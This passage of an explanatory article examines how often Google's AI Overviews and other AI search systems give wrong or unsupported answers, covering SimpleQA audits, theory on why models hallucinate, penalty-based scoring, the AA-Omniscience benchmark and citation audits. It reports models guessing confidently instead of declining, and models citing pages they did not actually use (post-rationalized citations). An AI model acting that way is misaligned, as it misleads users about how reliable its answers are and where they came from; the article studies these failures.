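Google's point applies more strongly to the figures for support, because deciding whether a passage backs a sentence is harder than comparing two dates. Webb defends the figures on the grounds that Oumi checked its graders by hand and allowed for their mistakes. In the example given, a person reviewed 25 correct overviews and found that HallOumi had made no false positive judgments and about 3% false negative ones. At three claims per overview, that is only about 75 claims, too few to rule out an error rate of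 several percent. A single mistaken verdict can also move an overview out of the fully supported group.

Google's best objection is that SimpleQA doesn't represent ordinary searches, which Webb's article mentions but doesn't really answer. A third of the SimpleQA answers are dates, and many of the questions are about obscure people and places. Most people look up better-known facts, and overviews probably get more of those right. But people also ask the kinds of questions that OpenAI deliberately left out of SimpleQA, such as those about facts that change, those with several reasonable answers, and requests for advice on treating a rash. The error rate may well be higher for these, as Braintrust's results for news questions suggest. The 9% figure is therefore probably too high for simple, stable facts, but it could be too high or too low for Google searches as a whole.

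Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid". But he defended Oumi's method of querying the ordinary search page, because companies rarely give researchers a better way to test these products. He also said that outside evaluations are crucial to avoid conflicts of interest.

Google is in the best position to solve the problem because it knows what people search for, but its own tests don't solve it either. For one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's researchers started with questions that had interested many users, but kept only those that were difficult for models. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, noted in the same article by Ortiz that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own. Google could show whether 9% is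 too high by having people outside the company grade its answers to a random sample of real queries.

### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

The most alarming number in the Times article, tens of millions of wrong answers from Google every hour, was extrapolated from the more than five trillion searches Google handles a year. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If 10% of them produce a wrong answer, that makes 57 million an hour, the figure TechSpot printed. At the measured error rate of 9%, it would be 51 million.

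The calculation assumes that every search shows an AI answer, which is false. It also assumes that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA, which nobody has shown. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a much lower estimate from the same study, up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. That figure comes from applying a 9% error rate to half of all searches.

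In the table below, the 10% column uses the Times's rounded error rate. The 5% and 1% columns illustrate what would follow if ordinary questions were easier.

| Share of searches that show an overview | Wrong answers an hour at 10% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the assumption behind 57 million) | 57 million | 29 million | 5.7 million |
| 42% (Agarwal and Sen, everyday searches) | 24 million | 12 million | 2.4 million |
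| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues, trending queries) | 7.8 million | 3.9 million | 0.8 million |

Using the lowest share, 13.7%, reduces the original figure to about 8 million. That share is probably too low for ordinary use, because questions bring up overviews far more often than other queries, and most of the trending queries that Xu and colleagues used were not phrased as questions. Agarwal and Sen's 42% is the better estimate, although it comes only from Americans and the five trillion searches are worldwide.

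Also, not all searches with an overview are factual questions. Some people want a recipe or a list of things to do in Lisbon, and an error rate for dates and names doesn't apply to those searches. But the calculation counts only wrong answers to the question asked, so false claims elsewhere in an overview would add to the total. It also counts every wrong answer that Google shows, whether or not anybody reads or believes it.

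"Tens of millions" is possible with an error rate of 10% and overviews on 42% of searches, but not if the error rate on everyday questions is a few percent. Even the smallest number in the table comes to about 19 million wrong answers a day. At Google's scale, almost any error rate produces a huge total, so the total is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is likely to be right.

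## Guessing versus declining to answer

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than its GPT-5-mini, so it ranks higher when only right answers are counted. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*). People who get a wrong answer usually don't know to look elsewhere, as they would if the model had declined to answer.

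A system's accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, its error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and its abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. These definitions assume that each question has a known answer, and they leave aside partly right answers. Suppose system A gets 57 of 100 questions right, gets 37 wrong and declines 6, while system B gets 57 right, gets 13 wrong and declines 30. Both have an accuracy of 57%, but A gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

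To decline the right questions, a system needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. It is calibrated if these estimates match the results, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A system that is usually wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low. But calibration alone doesn't protect users, because a calibrated system may still answer every question and never show its confidence.

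### Errors on rarely stated facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors, tries to explain why models guess so much. The explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so if the collection never gives a person's birthday, the model can't work it out. It has still learned that a date usually follows "was born on". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

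The paper makes this precise by comparing writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. The test for the easier task is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can take this test: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| as the number of valid statements, the paper proves that

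error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. A model that can't distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore produce wrong ones. It could avoid this by always writing "I don't know", but then it would be bad at predicting text, which is what pretraining optimizes.

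A second theorem estimates how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once matters because it indicates how many birthdays are missing from the text, not because the model forgets the ones it saw once. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items appearing once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be one the sample missed.

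The 20% is approximate because the theorem subtracts several corrections, the largest of which can be (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

The theorem covers an idealized case in which facts have no pattern and the training text has no errors, but real models behave roughly this way. They rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it so often. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on nonexistent concepts, describes it as well established that models fabricate most about rare concepts. It also found that models treat invented concepts much like rare ones.

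### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers train a model further after pretraining, and they could teach it then to admit when it doesn't know. The paper's second premise is that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is a better strategy than declining to answer.

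Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains false claims.

The argument also depends on these scores affecting how companies build their models. Kalai and colleagues say the scores do, because developers use them when choosing data and training methods and when deciding which model to release. That seems likely given how prominently companies advertise benchmark results. This step is harder to establish than the other two, since outsiders rarely see how a company chose between versions of a model.

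### A penalty with a stated threshold

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in the question itself. The instruction sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, and so p > t. Answering pays only when the model is more than t confident. The table shows the expected score for three levels of confidence:

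| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT exam used to have them. Kalai and his co-authors want test designers to state the penalty openly and add it to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that another specialized hallucination test would do little if dozens of better-known tests kept rewarding guesses. A hidden penalty also makes comparisons between models unfair, because a cautious model will win only if the penalty is high.

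The Nature paper tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the method cut errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

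The result at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the method there and had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. But the comparison at the start of this section still supports the basic point. When the question states the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini becomes more accurate than o4-mini, partly because it had been declining some questions that it could have guessed correctly.

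### Objections to the argument

Commentators, including The Algorithmic Bridge in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, have pointed out that none of this is very new. The 2025 paper acknowledges earlier work on the problem with right-or-wrong grading, and Wei and colleagues had already suggested a penalty for wrong answers when they introduced SimpleQA. The lack of novelty is a fair objection to the paper's reception but not to its reasoning. If people have understood the problem for years, it is more plausible that the obstacle is getting the main leaderboards to change.

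A more serious objection is that benchmarks may not be the main cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that developers also train models on human ratings, and that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model can learn to bluff from those ratings even if every benchmark penalizes bluffing. The paper reproduces a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward. This suggests that later training harms calibration, but it doesn't show whether benchmark scores or human preferences were responsible.

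The remedy also requires models to estimate reasonably well whether their answers are correct. In the Nature experiment, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Without the method of comparing two answers, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, and SimpleQA has too few faulty questions to explain that error rate.

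*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that models will always hallucinate at some baseline rate, however they are scored, and that bad incentives raise that rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are inevitable only in models that have just been pretrained. A system that used a calculator and a database of answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless as a search product. The practical question is how many right answers a system has to give up to avoid most of the wrong ones.

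The theory leaves out an important kind of error in AI search, in which the system relies on a bad source. Copilot had a news story as a source when it wrote that NATO had 30 members, so it could have been highly confident and still wrong. Penalizing wrong answers makes a system more cautious when its confidence is low, but a bad source may not lower its confidence. The paper does cover searches that find nothing useful, because right-or-wrong scoring then rewards guessing just as it does without search.

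It's also unclear who would set the threshold in a real product. Kalai and colleagues note that expanding an acronym incorrectly does less harm than misstating an elevator's weight limit. A benchmark can state a penalty for each question, but people don't type a penalty into a search box, so the company has to choose for them.

### How AA-Omniscience measures guessing

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a benchmark that measures knowledge and guessing separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. The model being tested has no web search and is told to give just the answer. It is also told that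 admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so a reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

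The rate is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it is quite different from how often the model is wrong. A separate net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, but the instructions don't include this penalty or threshold.

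For system A, the hallucination rate is 37/(37 + 6), or 86%, even though it answered only 37% of the questions wrongly. The table compares it with system B and with a third invented system, C, which knows much more but almost never declines:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 57 | 90 |
| Wrong | 37 | 13 | 9 |
| Declined | 6 | 30 | 1 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 39% | 19% | 9% |
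| Hallucination rate | 86% | 30% | 90% |
| Net score | 20 | 44 | 81 |

C has the highest hallucination rate but the fewest wrong answers. Someone choosing a product should care more about the error rate, while a researcher studying whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly would want the hallucination rate.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were a real example of a pair like A and B. In Jackson and colleagues' first results, both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. This means Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%.

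A low hallucination rate can also come from declining nearly everything. At one point in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. The net score has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the original study.

### The scores in late 2026

OpenAI did make a large improvement. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with both models at their highest effort setting. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so Astra didn't improve simply by declining questions that Sol would have got right.

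The article's summary is that Astra "hallucinates half as much". Its hallucination rate fell by 45%, but Astra also answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong. If accuracy had risen from 57% to 61% (figures chosen only for illustration), the share of all questions answered wrongly would have fallen from about 40% to 20%.

Those scores are from the first version of the benchmark. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and the new version has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it, so the old and new figures aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' page for the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. The best net score in the original study was 4.8,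 on an easier set of questions.

Two models in Google's Gemini 4 family, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the new version, at 4%. This is a big change for Google. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led on net score because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high. A model with a 4% hallucination rate answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, even if it gets nothing right. Fable 5.2 therefore gives at least three times as many wrong answers as these Gemini models, but also more right ones.

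Whether guessing or declining is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose Gemini 4 Argon got 60% of the questions right, again a figure chosen for illustration, and 1.6% wrong. With a penalty of 1, Fable would score 67 and Argon about 58. With a penalty of 3, Argon would score about 55 and Fable 43. People who can check an answer quickly might prefer Fable, but Argon is probably the better choice for those who can't, because it declines more often.

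Artificial Analysis now penalizes wrong guesses in its overall ranking of models, which is close to what Kalai and his co-authors asked for. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the overall index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. But with this combination, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, ones it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. Its wrong answers would still be 12% of all questions, but they would rise from 57% to 60% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which would subtract 0.14 points. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would not have this problem.

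### What the test leaves out

A developer whose model scores poorly can object that the test turns off web search, which its product would use. This is a strong objection, since scores from memory poorly predicted scores with search in Braintrust's test. Jackson and colleagues respond that a model with tools still needs some background knowledge to search efficiently, and that a model that recognizes what it doesn't know is better at deciding when to search. That is reasonable, but it makes the hallucination rate a measure of only one useful trait. AA-Omniscience doesn't test how often the same model guesses after a failed search.

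Developers can also object that a real answer may carry a warning, such as "probably" or "I couldn't confirm this". The benchmark allows for some hedging. One example in its grading instructions asks who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet, but a reply that says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, counts as not attempted. The instructions have no category for a milder hedge, though, so "probably Goldman" would most likely count as wrong. The model also has to give just the answer, so it has little room to explain its doubts, whereas a search product could explain them.

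## Whether the cited sources support the answer

AA-Omniscience tests models with web search off, so it can't measure whether a search product's answers match the pages they cite. To check that, a grader needs only the answer and the cited pages, not an answer key, so researchers can use any question people ask, including ones with no single correct answer. This check measures grounding, which is how far the cited pages support an answer's claims, but it doesn't directly measure whether those claims are true.

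Three 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews put the share of unsupported claims at 11%, 33% and 43%. Much of the difference comes from choices the researchers made while checking.

### How claim-by-claim checking works

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of the three audits and published the instructions they gave their model. They first use a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into claims, which are statements that evidence could confirm or refute. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the model replaces "he" with the person's name. If the overview reports that John Smith said a law would take effect in July 2026, the claim keeps the attribution to Smith, because he could have said so and been wrong. The model leaves out opinions, headings and advice to the reader.

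The researchers then tried to download the cited pages and got the text of more than 99% of those they tried. They skipped Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Reddit and similar sites, which often require a login or block automated visits. Those sites accounted for 14% of the links.

The same model then compares each claim with the full text of all the downloaded pages and gives it one of five labels: directly supported, supported only in broader terms, contradicted, disputed between pages, or not mentioned. The model is also instructed to check that each number belongs to the right person or thing, because an overview can copy two correct figures from a page and swap them.

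The "broader terms" label is generous. One overview gave 10:30 p.m. Eastern time as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. Xu and colleagues counted this claim as supported, although none of the cited pages gave an end time for that year. One page mentioned 10:30 for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the show's usual length as about three and a half hours.

Finally, people check a sample of the model's work. Two annotators compared 100 overviews with the lists of claims the model had extracted from them. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts. For example, its list for the overview about the 2026 NFL Draft included the channels ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes but left out ESPN. The missing facts never reached the grading step, so the published error rate doesn't cover them. Two annotators also reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label,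 and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had been too lenient.

### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues' 55,393 trending queries brought up 7,583 overviews, or 13.7%. The share ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure, and it was only 7.5% for politics. After the researchers removed overviews without any claims or readable pages, 7,491 remained, with 98,020 claims:

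| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim directly | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree | 1,367 | 1.4% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported, although Google says it designed the overviews to show only information that top web results support. But the cited pages supported 93% of the claims in the median overview, and only 205 overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims.

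The 11% could be too high because the researchers skipped social media, and an overview may have taken a fact from a YouTube video that the grader never saw. Xu and colleagues calculate that the rate would fall to about 5.3% if the skipped pages supported every claim that the other pages contradicted or didn't mention, in the overviews that cited them. That figure is too low by their own definitions, because a claim still counts as unsupported if one cited page supports it and another contradicts it. If the skipped pages supported only the claims that no other page mentioned, the rate would fall to about 6.7%.

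Weather answers also inflate the rate of unsupported claims, because the forecast pages they link to keep changing. Most weather queries fall in the climate category, where cited pages supported only 48% of claims. But that category has just 128 overviews. If they had an average number of claims, leaving them out would lower the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

The 11.0% rate could also be too low. The annotators found that one of the 20 "direct" verdicts they checked and one of the 20 "broader" ones were too lenient. If both claims were unsupported, and the model was wrong equally often on the verdicts they didn't check, the true rate would be about 15%. Counting the "broader terms" claims as unsupported would also raise it to about 15%. A range of 7% to 15% is therefore more realistic than a single figure.

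### Health questions

The result was much worse for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and were longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them.

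Of the 3,481 overviews, 327 cited no sources. This was more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). The high-risk group included emergencies and questions for which an oversimplified answer could leave out something crucial.

The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and compared it only with the pages linked to that statement. They graded the statements with HallOumi-8B, a publicly released model from Oumi, and obtained verdicts on 12,175 of them. Another 4,996 statements contained factual claims but no link. The rest were headings, conversational text or statements that the researchers couldn't settle because a linked page was unreadable.

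HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements it judged as supported. One unsupported statement appeared in an overview for a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

To check HallOumi, two people judged 100 statements themselves. They found that the cited pages supported 67, of which HallOumi had recognized 51, or 76.1%. Of the 33 unsupported statements, HallOumi had wrongly accepted 3, or 9.1%. So the model was stricter than people in 16 of the 19 disagreements. These figures make it possible to correct the 47.1%. If s is the true share of supported statements, the share that HallOumi accepts should be

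0.761s + 0.091(1 − s)

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives s = 0.567, so the corrected estimate is that cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements.

Agnoli and colleagues also measured the quality of the answers. Physicians had written a set of criteria for each HealthBench question, and GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against them. On each criterion, an answer can gain up to 10 points for including something it should or lose up to 10 for including something it shouldn't. For example, an answer loses 8 points if it advises a patient to take a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one.

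The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and wrong statements for only 11%, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were false. The criteria were also somewhat unfavorable to Google, because the physicians wrote them for chatbot replies, which tend to be longer than overviews.

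The specific errors are more worrying. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. That is about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those graded. One example is advice to check a patient's blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Other overviews may contain harmful claims that the physicians didn't anticipate.

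Broader checks gave better results. Overviews recommended care with the right urgency for 94.9% of the emergency questions, and 93.4% of 861 overviews passed a general check for factual errors. But among the passing overviews that had a specific claim to avoid, 28% made that claim. A grader apparently misses many errors unless it is told which ones to look for.

GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts slightly better than physicians' verdicts matched one another. But that comparison used only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, and the 22.2% depends on criteria written for particular questions. The human coders had no clinical training, so they did not check those verdicts. The figure is alarming enough to justify having physicians reread the 460 or so overviews.

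### Why the audits disagree

The 33% comes from Oumi's study, in which the cited passages supported 67% of the claims in overviews on SimpleQA questions. The three audits differ in almost every step:

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb (Oumi) | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | SimpleQA | Health conversations |
| Unit | Single fact | Sentence | Paragraph or bullet point |
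| Text the grader used | All pages the overview cited, in full | Only the passages the links pointed to | Pages linked to that statement, in full |
| Unreadable pages | Claim fails unless another page supports it | Whole overview left out | Statement left out unless another page supports it |
| Human check | 100 verdicts; 2 too lenient | 25 overviews; about 3% false negatives | 100 statements; 16 too strict, 3 too lenient |
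| Unsupported | 11.0% | 33% | 52.9%, or 43.3% corrected |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Xu and colleagues found fewer unsupported claims partly because Xu's queries were much simpler. That is probably true, but Agnoli's own results suggest the effect is small. The share of supported claims fell only from 52% on the least complex questions to 46% on the most complex. When Agnoli and colleagues kept only single messages of 44 words or fewer, the share rose from 47.1% to 49.9%.

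The subject doesn't explain the gap either. Health was the best-supported category in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 94.8%, although it had only 74 overviews. Two audits of the same product, about five months apart, put the unsupported share for health at 5% and 43%. Some of this difference arises because Xu and colleagues' instructions exclude advice, which is much of what people want from a health answer. Their grader would never have received the sentence about keeping the child awake.

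The unsupported rate also depends on how much text is checked as one unit. If cited pages support each fact with a probability of 89%, independently of the others, they fully support a sentence that combines three facts with a probability of 0.89³, or about 70%. The same overviews could therefore have an unsupported rate of 11% for single facts and 30% for such sentences. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, a second rule lowered the unsupported rate, because a statement passed if half of its factual sentences did.

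Which pages the grader may use also affects the result. If an overview takes a fact from one page but links to another beside it, Xu and colleagues count the fact as supported, and Agnoli and colleagues don't. Chatbots misplace links often enough for this to matter. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent prompts to the same companies' models. Only 30% to 46% of claims were supported by the link directly after them, and a substantial share of the rest were supported by a different link in the same answer. Oumi's rule was stricter in another way, since support elsewhere on the right page might not count.

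A strict grader can give low scores even to links that work and lead to relevant pages. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write long reports with links. Their grader fails a claim if the linked page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. It also treats a link as the source for all earlier sentences in the passage that have no link of their own. Across 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

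Searching more made the reports worse by this measure. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. The rule about preceding sentences might also lower the share, if longer reports have more sentences per link.

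Agnoli and colleagues left out 2,618 statements that the readable pages didn't support and that had at least one linked page the researchers couldn't open. Their uncorrected support rate would rise from 47% to 56% if the missing pages supported all of these statements, and fall to 39% if they supported none.

The human checks are too small to show how much of the gap comes from the graders. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with all 20 of the "not mentioned" verdicts they checked, but a grader that is wrong 14% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 right about 5% of the time. Agnoli and colleagues had only one person judge each statement, so some of HallOumi's apparent mistakes may be human ones. People don't always agree on what counts as support. Three annotators who judged 30 examples for Amani and colleagues agreed with one another 78% of the time.

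Agnoli and colleagues say Oumi's 67% came from the same HallOumi model, but Oumi used the newer HallOumi++. The difference between 47% and 67% therefore reflects different graders as well as different questions. Coincidentally, the people who checked Agnoli and colleagues' 100 statements also found that 67% were supported.

The figures measure different things. Xu and colleagues' 11% is the best guide to whether any of the linked pages backs a particular fact in an overview about the news or sports. Someone who clicks the link beside a piece of health advice should expect a rate closer to Agnoli and colleagues' 43%.

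### Whether supported answers are more accurate

Agnoli and colleagues expected better-supported overviews to score higher on the physicians' criteria, but they found no relation. The correlation was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.05. For short questions it was 0.06, still very weak. Overviews without links earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with links earned 39.2%.

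Despite this result, supported claims may still be more likely to be true than unsupported ones. Most of the lost points were for omissions, and an overview can leave out a warning sign even if its sources support every sentence. The measurements were also noisy, because HallOumi judged only about four statements in each overview that had links, and its verdicts differed from people's on 19 of the 100 statements they checked. This noise would hide part of any real relation.

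Studies of individual claims do find a relation. Amani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search the web and rate the factual accuracy of claims from 1 to 5:

| Chatbot | Supported by the link after the claim | No support on any page the system cited or retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 3.92 |

The difference for Claude could be due to chance, because the estimates are imprecise. The method may also exaggerate the relation for all four chatbots. If a fact appears on a page that is easy to find, the chatbot is more likely to link to that page, and the grader is more likely to find it and confirm the fact. A true but obscure claim would be less likely to get a supporting link and less likely to be confirmed.

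Oumi's data avoid this problem because SimpleQA has an answer key. In Webb's breakdown, the cited passages supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in wrong ones. Support is therefore loosely correlated with accuracy when the question asks for a single fact.

### Three explanations for the missing relation

Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations for their result and say that their data can't distinguish between them. More than one may be right.

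An overview can repeat its sources faithfully and still be wrong, as Copilot was about NATO, because the sources are outdated or differ from medical consensus. If this were the main reason for errors, overviews that cited better pages should have scored higher. But the scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with a measure of a page's authority and −0.05 with a measure of its transparency. This is a weak test because the two measures are based on things like the author's credentials and the date of the last update, not on whether the medical advice is right.

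Gemini may instead write the answer mostly from its weights, so the pages would make little difference to accuracy. That would explain why overviews with and without links score similarly. But an overview without links may still draw on retrieved pages. Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the system had retrieved but not cited.

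The best test would give Gemini the same questions with and without retrieval. Amani and colleagues did this with other models, using prompts on which each model had chosen to search. Turning search off lowered the average factual accuracy score from 3.50 to 2.81 for GPT-5.3, from 3.81 to 3.30 for Grok 4.3 and from 3.13 to 2.50 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. Retrieved pages therefore usually improve an answer, so Gemini's weights are less likely to be the whole explanation.

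The system might also write the answer first and then look for pages that fit it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. In the paper's terms, a citation is correct if the page supports the sentence and faithful if the model actually used the page, so a correct citation can still be unfaithful. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

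Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages and required it to cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

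The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Almost none of these citations would have moved without the added words. Other researchers had trained three versions of the model to search by rewarding correct answers, and these versions were about as easy to mislead.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions was unfaithful. But their experiment measures how often a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, which is slightly different. Ordinary passages don't contain phrases copied from the answer, so the share of unfaithful citations in normal use could be lower or higher. The model is also far smaller than Gemini. The experiment shows that a model can choose its citations by matching words, so this explanation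 is plausible for overviews but not established.

### What readers gain from checking the sources

A reader who opens a linked page and finds that it supports the claim has evidence for the claim, whether or not the model used the page. Citing a page the model didn't use misleads people who see the link and assume, without clicking, that the answer came from that page. Links are a poor reason to trust an answer, since the health overviews that had them scored no better than those that didn't.

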